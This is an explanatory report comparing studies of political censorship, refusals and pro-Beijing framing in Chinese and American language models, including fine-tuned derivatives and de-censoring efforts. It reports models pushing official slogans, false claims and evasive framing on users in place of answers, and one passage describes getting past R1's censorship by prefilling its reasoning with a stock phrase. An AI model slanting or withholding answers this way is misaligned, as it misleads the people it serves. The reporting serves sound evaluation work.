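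On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish political criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). They refused 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Developer | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
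| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

Three of the American models had a wider gap than either DeepSeek model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. Refusing to criticise Xi is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that Chinese rules shaped a model.

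The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. It suspects that models pick up weak associations from their training data and that post-training has stronger and more consistent effects. Some models cited local laws or the danger to protesters, but a model's stated reasons don't reliably explain why it refused. Local speech laws can't explain everything either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, which doesn't punish such criticism, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four free places.

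When the researchers asked for opinions, such as whether a leader had done a good job or deserved support, DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the Chinese side in all 60 of its answers about China, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of 56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3% of its answers, though it gave only 31 clear ones, and Grok 4 Fast in 2%. In English, some American models tended to avoid criticising the Chinese government, as DeepSeek's did, but they did not endorse it in the same way.

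To estimate how much bias Chinese rules add, an analyst therefore needs a baseline. The obvious one is an American model that answers the same questions in the same language. It is imperfect because American companies make their own political choices in post-training and may use less Chinese text. But without a baseline, the analyst would also attribute to the rules any bias that a model absorbed from the web.

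This also complicates the claim that open-weight models are the state's most likely means of influence. A newsroom that refuses to use Chinese models can still get some of the party's wording from an American one, especially if its reporters work in Chinese. Waight and colleagues worry that governments will notice this and start publishing text with AI training in mind. A government that did so could influence foreign models without releasing weights or giving orders to a developer.

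## How much censorship and official framing do released Chinese models show?

Researchers have reported political censorship rates in Chinese models from almost zero to almost 100%, and two teams reported very different rates for the same model. The researchers tested models of different ages in different ways. Some counted only refusals as censorship, some counted only official talking points, and others counted both.

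### Refusals in the early models

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four were Chinese: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and a DeepSeek model from 2025. The other five were American: two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researchers used APIs instead of the consumer apps and asked most of the models each question 100 times. They asked in both Chinese and English, except with Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese.

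The questions came from three lists of subjects the Chinese government is known to restrict or dislike: events censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. Each question asked the model to introduce a person, event, law or organisation. The researchers counted short answers containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals. This method agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time, but would tend to miss long, polite deflections.

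Pan and Xu got these results for the Chinese-language questions, averaged here over the settings they tried:

| Model | Origin | Refusals | Average length (characters) | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% | 170 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 270 | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 180 | 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 420 | 9% |
| Llama 2, uncensored | US | 3% | 320 | not measured |
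| GPT-4 | US | 2% | 380 | 10% |
| Llama 2 | US | 1% | 310 | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 0% | 520 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | US | 0% | 980 | 8% |

The Chinese models all refused more often than the American ones. Even ChatGLM refused three times as often as any American model. Response length doesn't separate the two groups cleanly, because ChatGLM wrote more than GPT-4. BaiChuan seems as accurate as GPT-4o, but it answered only about 40% of the questions, and roughly a fifth of those answers were completely wrong.

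Some of the wrong answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. When the researchers asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and did not mention the Great Firewall. A few answers were made up, such as one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. That could be censorship, but weak models also make up biographies of people they know little about.

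Pan and Xu examined how much of the gap comes from language. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as the Charity Law and Deng Xiaoping, the gap between the two groups mostly closed. This suggests that the Chinese models did not refuse simply because they were less capable, since they should then have done badly on both kinds of question.

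ChatGLM's developers released the tested version before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. Its low refusal rate is consistent with the rules having caused the later censorship. But it is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain the result. They do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the gap.

All of these models are now old. Three of the four Chinese ones date from 2023, and the researchers wrote their questions in June of that year. The study is good evidence that Chinese models of that period refused political questions far more often than American ones, but it is little evidence about the Chinese models that people download today.

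### Slogans instead of refusals

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the open weights of DeepSeek-R1. They took their topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and collected English questions on those topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept only the 10,030 that R1 censored.

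R1 censored 100% of the final set because the researchers chose questions that it censored. The set is useful for studying how R1 censors and for comparing it with other models, but not for estimating how often R1 censors.

The comparison with American models was meant to remove questions that any cautious model would decline. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of an older public set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects, because many were requests for help with something harmful, such as hacking, in a Chinese setting. A researcher who gave that set only to R1 would have mistaken a lot of ordinary caution for political control.

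In this study, a censored answer is one where R1 skips the reasoning it normally writes out and goes straight to a stock reply. Of these replies, 97.3% were positive statements about China and 2.7% were outright refusals, so a count of refusals alone would have missed nearly all of them. Asked about the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 declared that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and looked forward to reunification.

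Naseh and colleagues ran a separate test to estimate how often R1 behaves like this. They had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories and did not filter them by R1's response. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. Its lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

The researchers also gave the 10,030 questions to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba that they ran themselves. It clearly refused only 13, compared with the roughly 270 that R1 refused outright. Naseh and colleagues report no strong pattern of censorship in QwQ, but they don't say how many stock patriotic answers it gave, and such answers made up almost all of R1's censorship. The comparison also favours QwQ because the questions are ones that R1 is known to fail. Still, the result shows that a Chinese company could release a model that seldom refused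 these questions, although the same model was much stricter on Alibaba's own website.

Even models from one company differ widely. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model on which DeepSeek built R1, censored 13.4% of the same questions when the researchers accessed it through Microsoft's cloud service. Nearly all of those answers were again slogans rather than refusals.

R1's censorship also depended on the task. The researchers asked it to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no censorship. They could also get around the censorship of direct questions by starting R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary. It then produced reasoning and a full answer to almost 98% of the questions. A journalist who uses R1 to translate a banned article might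 therefore never notice that it censors direct questions.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) tested R1 on topics from the same archive and found far less censorship. In February and March 2025, the researchers used DeepSeek's API to ask the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics. Twelve requests (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank response. In another 72 (about 11%), the answer contained none of the topic's key words, although the model's reasoning had used at least one. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the Maui wildfires, produced either result.

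The two teams counted censorship differently. If R1 replied to a question about Taiwan with a slogan about Taiwan, Naseh and colleagues would count the answer as censored, but Qiu and colleagues would not, because it uses the word "Taiwan". Qiu and colleagues' method could also mistake a frank answer that used other words for an evasion. The request to "comment on" an issue may also have made R1 more likely to reason. It produced reasoning for all but the twelve blocked topics, whereas the censored answers in *R1dacted* usually had none. The different routes might also explain this, but neither team compared them.

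Qiu and colleagues also looked for omissions within R1's answers. They had DeepSeek-V3 write answers from R1's reasoning and compared these with R1's own answers. R1's answers contained fewer references to transparency, government accountability and public mobilisation than V3's. Since V3 is also a DeepSeek model, the comparison would miss anything both models leave out.

### Talking points and false claims

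In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This ratio doesn't show how often either group did so, since 4% against 1% and 80% against 20% are both fourfold differences.

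In December 2025 CAISI published a "CCP alignment score" for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. For each question, CAISI has a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points and checks how many of them the model's answer agrees with. An answer that agrees with one of four talking points scores 25%. The model's score is the average over all the questions.

Kimi agreed, on average, with about 26% of the listed talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI describes the model as "highly censored" in Chinese, where it scored about the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. The score measures agreement rather than refusals, so a model that refused every question without asserting anything might score low, depending on how the measure counts refusals.

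CAISI expanded its set of questions and talking points between the two evaluations and warns that the scores are not directly comparable, so they can't show whether Chinese models became more or less aligned with the party during 2025. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 but published results only on the model's abilities and cost.

CAISI also has a political assignment. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the September 2025 announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to seek confirmation from people with other interests, and researchers without that assignment have found differences in the same direction.

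NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether five Chinese chatbots (Ernie, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao) repeat specific false claims. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) used ten false claims that pro-Beijing sources had spread between January and July 2025, including one that Taiwan's president holds a mainland Chinese identity card.

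In English, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 40% of answers, debunked it in 40%, and gave no real answer in 20%. In Chinese, the figures were 42%, 33% and 25%. The "60 percent" in the title is the English total for false answers and non-answers. About half of the answers in each language put forward the Chinese government's position, including some that did not repeat the false claim. For example, when asked about the identity card, Yuanbao replied that there was no such thing as a Taiwanese president.

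The comparison with Western chatbots was limited, because Lin and Sadeghi tested ten of them on only two of the ten claims. All ten debunked the claim about the identity card, but Meta's chatbot repeated the other, that China had seized a disputed reef near the Philippines. The results also apply mainly to the apps, because the claims were only months old and a downloaded model without web search would usually have had no information about them.

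In August 2026, NewsGuard published a larger audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026). It reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots' refusals.

### What recent models do

Most of these tests use questions about China, but CEIAS tested whether China's official line appears in answers about other countries. In April 2026 its researcher asked four Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5) the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics from cuisine to human rights. Claude scored each answer from 0, where any mention of China was relevant, to 3, where the answer barely addressed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

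On sensitive subjects, about a third of Kimi's answers and a quarter of DeepSeek's shifted to party messages. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. The subject of the question triggered this behaviour, and whether the country was friendly to China made little difference. Questions about food, geography and education mostly got normal answers.

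Qwen diverted much less than Kimi or DeepSeek on most subjects, but it gave a politically slanted answer to 97.5% of the questions about Taiwan. Even its answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine included the claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. A tester could therefore rank Qwen as one of the best of the four models or as the worst, depending on the questions they chose.

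CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host the models. Some hosts may add their own instructions or run a modified version of a model. The results therefore show what an OpenRouter user might have seen that month, which only approximates a test of the weights.

The German company Aleph Alpha tested six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive questions in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report on the results, Aleph Alpha's grading system rated only 17% to 41% of their answers as balanced, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for the French model Mistral Small. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Jarvis AI notes that Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and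 companies, so it has a commercial interest in making Chinese models look bad. The standard was also demanding, since Claude, an American model, failed it nearly a third of the time.

The broadest recent comparison comes from Vals AI, a company that tests models. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended political questions about China in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian and Spanish. He scored each model's "pro-China lean" between −1 and +1. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government positively by Western liberal standards, or sides with government authority on a question of principle. The last criterion is rather broad, because a model could meet it by favouring strong government everywhere, without favouring China's in particular.

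Ozerov found that the lean no longer appears mainly as refusal. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the official position instead. Some openly criticised Beijing. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and began to list the main areas of abuse.

Most of the models at the pro-China end of Ozerov's chart are Chinese, with DeepSeek R1 first, but Chinese and non-Chinese models overlap. Solar Pro 4, a South Korean model, ranks in the middle of the Chinese group, and the American model Laguna S 2.1 ranks as more pro-China than the Chinese models Ling 3.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. R1 ranks as more pro-China than DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash. This is one of the few comparisons of an old and a new model on the same questions, though it covers only one company.

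Test conditions changed the scores considerably. Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese, and the differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models. Telling a model that a US company was using it generally reduced the lean. The lean also typically fell when Ozerov ran Chinese models inside an agent harness, software that lets a model use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Restricting the models to yes-or-no answers changed some results substantially, and more of the models then reasoned about what answer was expected of them.

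This makes it hard to say what a model's "real" lean is. A company in Ohio that uses GLM-5.3 through a coding agent, with instructions that mention the company's location, should expect less slant than a student who types a question in Chinese with no instructions. But Ozerov also found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image generator, inserted official wording implying that Taiwan is part of China into routine tasks that were only loosely political. A user who asked for a list or a map would have no particular reason to check for that.

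In *Europe, we have a problem* (2026), Mendès France, a French writer on digital culture, found a much stronger effect in GLM than Ozerov's example suggests. The study draws on more than 4,400 answers in French, English and Chinese from models that European companies offer. GLM, which the French company Mistral offers alongside its own models, gave propaganda or refused 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English. Zhipu, GLM's developer, was not running the service, so its filters are unlikely to explain these results.

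The same test also found official framing in a French model, Mistral Medium. When asked in Chinese, it denied in 69 of 70 answers that there were camps in Xinjiang. It never did so in French or English, though Mendès France collected only ten answers in those languages. American models denied the camps existed in 2 of 138 answers.

### How to score a refusal

To score a model's political lean as a single number, researchers have to decide how to count refusals. Suppose they ask a hypothetical Model A 100 questions about China. It refuses 50, gives 30 answers favourable to the Chinese government, and 20 critical of it. Each favourable answer counts as +1 and each critical answer as −1.

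If refusals count as 0, the mean lean is (30 − 20) / 100, or 0.10. If researchers count each refusal as +1, on the view that silence serves the censor, the mean is (50 + 30 − 20) / 100, or 0.60. If they leave refusals out, only 50 answers remain, and the mean is (30 − 20) / 50, or 0.20. The same model can therefore score as nearly neutral or strongly pro-China, depending on how refusals are counted.

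The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that an invented Model B never refuses, and gives 60 favourable answers and 40 critical ones:

| Invented model | Refusals count as 0 | Refusals count as +1 | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (50 refusals, 30 favourable, 20 critical) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Model B (0 refusals, 60 favourable, 40 critical) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Model B is more pro-China than Model A by the first method, less pro-China by the second, and equally pro-China by the third. Yet a user would find the two very different, because Model A leaves half of the questions unanswered and Model B gives twice as many favourable answers as Model A.

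Ozerov sensibly lets readers switch between these three methods. NewsGuard's first audit is a real example of the same problem. If a repeated falsehood counts as +1 and a debunking as −1, the five chatbots' English answers average 0 when non-answers count as 0 or are left out, and 0.20 when non-answers count as +1. NewsGuard's fail rate for the same answers was 60%. All of these numbers are correct, but readers would get very different impressions depending on which one they saw.

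How refusals are counted affects American models' scores as well as Chinese ones, because American models also refuse. *Model Audit* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of its questions and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. When the audit's judge compared a model's Chinese and English answers, it usually ranked a proper answer above a refusal, even if the answer was only mildly positive. The researchers therefore excluded any question that a model had refused in either language, a departure from their original method. If they had instead counted refusals as support for the government, the Google model's score would have shifted about as much as DeepSeek's.

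It is usually better to report both the share of questions a model refuses and the slant of its remaining answers. The refusal rate matters more to a student trying to find out what happened in 1989, while slant matters more to a newsroom worried about biased summaries. Slant is measured only on the questions a model answers, so a model that answers easy questions frankly and refuses the hardest ones could look more balanced than it would if it answered them all.

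### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree most clearly about language. Lin and Sadeghi found nearly identical behaviour in English and Chinese and concluded that the official line was part of the chatbots' design. *Controlling information in the age of AI* also reports that questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same answers from chatbots as questions in Chinese. Tests that went around the consumer apps mostly found a large difference:

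| Test | What the figure measures | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Sadeghi, five chatbots | False claims repeated | 40% | 42% |
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking | Talking points agreed with | 7% | 26% |
| CEIAS, Kimi K2.5 | Official content displacing the answer | 41% | 83% |
| CEIAS, DeepSeek V3.2 | Official content displacing the answer | 35% | 75% |
| CEIAS, GLM-5 | Official content displacing the answer | 8% | 62% |
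| CEIAS, Qwen 3.5 | Official content displacing the answer | 14% | 14% |
| Mendès France, GLM on Mistral | Propaganda or refusal | 47% | 64% |

The CEIAS figures cover only the ten most sensitive subjects, so they are higher than they would be for all 40. The two columns within each row are comparable, but numbers from different tests are not.

One possible explanation is that the apps' filters and hidden instructions work in every language and hide a difference between languages that exists in the weights. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same questions in several languages to an app and to its downloadable model. This explanation would not account for Qwen 3.5, which showed no difference even though CEIAS also tested it outside the app. Alibaba may have trained that model more evenly across languages, or the questions may not have suited it.

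How each study accessed the models also helps explain why NewsGuard's Lin and Blachez found in August 2026 that refusals caused most of the gap, while Ozerov found two months later that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse. NewsGuard tested chatbots, where a company can block a question before it reaches the model, so Ozerov's finding is better evidence about open-weight models.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. Pan and Xu looked for subjects the government restricts, Naseh and colleagues selected the questions that R1 failed, and CEIAS included questions about food. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but the resulting percentages depend on the questions as well as the model. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions but less than a quarter of those in *Model Audit*.

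Many of these studies used an AI model, often an American one, to judge the answers, which adds another source of error. American models lean towards Beijing in Chinese, as the previous section described, so an American judge might miss some official framing in Chinese answers. It might also treat a typical Western position as neutral. Researchers can limit the problem by having people check a sample, as Pan and Xu did for their refusal and accuracy measures.

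Despite these differences, tests that included American models for comparison have mostly found that Chinese models refuse more, favour Beijing more, or both. Academics, companies and a government agency reported this result between 2023 and late 2026, using several scoring methods. A single figure for "Chinese models" is much harder to defend because the models differ so much from one another. In the CEIAS test, GLM-5 diverted 8% of its English answers on the most sensitive subjects, while Kimi K2.5 diverted 41%.

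The evidence that slanted answers have replaced refusals is weaker. The early models Pan and Xu tested refused often and most of the recent ones Ozerov tested do not, but the two studies used different questions and measures. R1 was already giving slogans instead of refusals in early 2025, so the apparent change may have more to do with what researchers count than with what companies do. Giving the same questions to every generation of Qwen or Kimi would settle the matter, and the older weights are still available.

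Few of these tests examine the released weights on their own. Naseh and colleagues ran QwQ themselves and studied R1's released weights, and Mendès France reached GLM through a European company, but most of the others used apps, the developers' own APIs or an intermediary. The results from released weights show that official framing can remain when a model is run outside China. They also show that the amount varies by model. R1 shows it on nearly every sensitive question, but nobody has properly measured how much QwQ shows.

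## Does the tilt survive when others adapt the model?

Most tests so far have put questions to Chinese models in the form their developers offer. But many people use versions that another company has downloaded, trained further, renamed and built into a product. Any of these steps could weaken the political tilt, leave it unchanged or add a new one.

### Where the downloaded models go

In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's news account, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Developers also favour Chinese models as a starting point for new ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites an estimate that Qwen alone accounted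 for 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. One company's servers might fetch the same file thousands of times, while another company might download it once and serve millions of customers from that copy. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, counted 444 million downloads of Alibaba's 333 open models by August 2025, and one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accounted for 105 million of them. The 41% figure is good evidence that developers like Chinese models, but those models may not produce 41% of the answers people read.

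The committees' three case studies give a better idea of how companies use the models after downloading them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and running costs for each. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

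The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor. It built Composer 2, the main model it sells under its own name, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. An earlier hint appeared in November 2025, when The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* mentioned that a new Cursor tool tended to switch to Chinese characters. Many Chinese models have licences that let companies build on them without disclosing it, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that tracing renamed models is much harder than locating foreign equipment.

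These case studies show how heavily the companies use the models, but not whether any customer received a slanted answer. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's press release for the report, describes an investigation into the models' origin, data and training, possible unauthorised distillation, and how companies obtain them. It does not mention testing the companies' products for political slant.

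Most of this work probably has nothing to do with Chinese politics. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the companies' uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Summarising a complaint about a broken shower leaves little room for bias towards the Chinese Communist Party. Even when a text is politically sensitive, the task may matter more than the subject, since DeepSeek-R1 censored its answers to direct questions but not its summaries and translations of banned articles.

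The opportunities may be rare, but they exist. An Airbnb guest might ask the assistant whether a flat in Taipei is in China, and Ozerov's tests for Vals AI found official wording about Taiwan in routine tasks. If one in 10,000 of Airbnb's exchanges touched on a subject like this, a rate invented for illustration, the assistant would have eight such exchanges a day, or nearly 3,000 a year. That would matter to the people who received a slanted answer, but a general-purpose chatbot with the same number of users would create far more exposure.

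### Products that kept the official line

The broadest evidence that the tilt survives adaptation comes from *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. The report tested models from ten companies, including original Chinese models and products that others had built on them. None was completely free of what the report regards as information guidance.

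One was a model from Abeja, a Japanese company that built it on Qwen2.5 and has received government grants for AI development. When the researchers asked in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations and added the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it described itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud and wrote that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. It also acknowledged Japan's control of some disputed islands when the question used only their Japanese name, Senkaku, but claimed them for China when the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu.

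The Malaysian company Zetrix built NurAI, a chatbot for Muslim users, on DeepSeek's V3. NurAI gave a balanced answer to an English question about "the history of Taiwan as its own country". When researchers misspelled "its" as "it's", NurAI answered that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. They concluded that the typo had made the model revert to its original training. They may be right, but models often respond differently to small changes in wording, and one misspelled question can't establish why NurAI did.

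NurAI is also unusual because DeepSeek's staff helped build it under an arrangement between governments. Malaysia has its own one-China policy, so Zetrix may have wanted some of the answers that the researchers attributed to Beijing. Abeja is a better example of a company that adapted a Chinese model for its own purposes and kept political positions it had no obvious reason to want.

The researchers usually asked each question three times and read the answers themselves, looking for slogans, official claims and one-sided emphasis. This method suits a search for subtle framing, but it gives no rate that can be compared across models. A few bad answers could also make a company fail the test of being "completely free" of guidance. The result shows that adapted models can keep the official line, but not how much of it a typical one keeps.

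Ito and Takaguchi measured this, but only for refusals. They found 19 open models that six companies in Japan had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025. They tested four models that Japanese companies had derived from Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama. They asked each model 300 questions in Chinese about subversion, national security and image, and separatism. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to help companies check their models against the official requirements.

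| Group | Models | Average share of answers with a refusal or reservation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 17 | 40.7% | 0% to 67% |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0% to 35.7% |
| Llama models | 4 | 5.8% | 0% to 21.3% |

The derivatives differ more than the averages suggest. Two never refused, one refused 11% of the time, and the fourth refused 35.7% of the time, close to the Chinese average. One model also accounts for nearly all of the Llama group's refusals. With only four models in each group, the gap between 11.7% and 5.8% is weak evidence that derivatives of Chinese models generally refuse more often than American models.

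The wording of the answers is more persuasive evidence that the tilt survives. One Japanese derivative cited the Chinese constitution and called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, and another called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. Many of the questions asked for help with things that a cautious model might decline anyway, such as spreading false information, but ordinary caution would not explain these replies.

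Ito and Takaguchi counted an answer as a refusal or reservation if it contained a stock phrase such as "sorry", "cannot answer" or "as an AI language model". This method would miss a slanted answer without such a phrase, but when the researchers read individual answers, they found that two of the four derivatives had lost much of the political character. They could not explain why these two differed from the others, since all four had been further pre-trained on Japanese text.

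The test used Chinese questions, but a Japanese customer would normally write in Japanese. Ito and Takaguchi also withheld the names of the derivatives, so readers cannot compare each one with the version of Qwen it came from. Making that comparison with the same questions in Japanese would show how much of the tilt the adaptation removed.

### Deliberate attempts to remove it

In the best-known early attempt, the American AI search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and released the result as R1 1776 in February 2025. Lin says work of this type reduced political refusals while preserving R1's ability to reason.

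*Guided Intelligence* is less optimistic. It reports that versions of DeepSeek edited to stop refusing still used the official framing in their answers. It also cites studies in which an uncensored model began censoring again after quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. People who download an uncensored model to a laptop often use a quantised copy, so a test of the full-size model may not show how their copy behaves.

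Two recent projects tried to remove the tilt from the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. In the first, Interpretic AI released an edited version on 31 October 2026. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* and its Chinese version, *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), summarise the results from the company's model page. Interpretic asked both models Pan and Xu's 145 questions in Chinese and treated 113 of them as politically sensitive. The original model censored its answers to 98 of the 113 (86.7%), and the edited model censored four (3.5%).

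That is a large change, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* notes that nobody outside Interpretic had reproduced it by 1 November. Another language model judged the answers, and Interpretic did not name it, mention any human checks, or publish a paper or code for the edit. Interpretic publishes modified models, so it benefits from finding heavy censorship in the original and very little in its own version. Hirundo, which sells a service for evaluating and correcting open models, has a similar interest in the modified Qwen model it released that month.

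Interpretic warns that an answer with substance is not necessarily correct. The other project measured this difference. Nous Research, an American AI company, fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on answers from an American open-weight model and released the result in November 2026. *Arete-27B* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, gives the company's results on 803 English prompts. The share of answers that adopted the Chinese government's position fell from 22% to 0.9%, but the average score for factual accuracy rose only from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5.

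The fine-tuning removed almost all of the endorsement but closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect factual score. This may be because training a model to stop repeating a slogan does not teach it facts it never learned. A model trained on little text about the 1989 crackdown could start discussing it and still get the details wrong. The model's size may also limit its accuracy, since 27 billion weights is small by current standards. Nous Research has its own interest in the result, but it published the prompts and training data, so others can check its measurements.

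In one test, 86.7% of the original Qwen3.8-27B's answers were censored, while in the other, 22% adopted the official position. The companies used different questions and counted different things, but language probably contributed to the gap too, since Interpretic asked in Chinese and Nous Research in English. Neither result shows how the company's modified model behaves in the other language, so a company with customers in Taiwan would need to test Nous Research's model in Chinese before relying on the 0.9% figure.

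An adopter may also remove some of the tilt without trying. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how DeepSeek-R1 and a set of mostly Western models answered 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers consistently differed from the others, but those from a copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not. The serving software could be responsible, because in Naseh and colleagues' tests, starting R1's reasoning with a few ordinary words got around most of its censorship. If so, the tilt could return when a company moves the same weights to another host.

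Access to other information can help as well. *Guided Intelligence* found that Kimi K2 Thinking stayed close to official narratives when it had no web access. Moonshot's international chatbot, which could search the web, gave balanced answers about Taiwan's democracy and freedom of religion and drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch. But when asked to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the chatbot always put the same study tour of southern Xinjiang first. One of the universities behind the tour had worked with Xinjiang's government on messaging for foreigners.

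### Training another model on the answers

CTGT, an American AI company, tested whether a Chinese model's censorship would pass to a different model through distillation. DeepSeek V4 Flash denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the student model trained on its outputs described "internment-type facilities" (Albergotti, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Semafor, July 2026).

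The headline is misleading, because CTGT did not remove any censorship from the student. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, explains in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* (posted as cgorlla) that the student began as GPT-OSS-120B, an American open-weight model from OpenAI. CTGT trained it on DeepSeek's answers to finance problems, which contained nothing sensitive about China. The experiment tested whether an American model would pick up Chinese censorship from unrelated material, and found that it did not.

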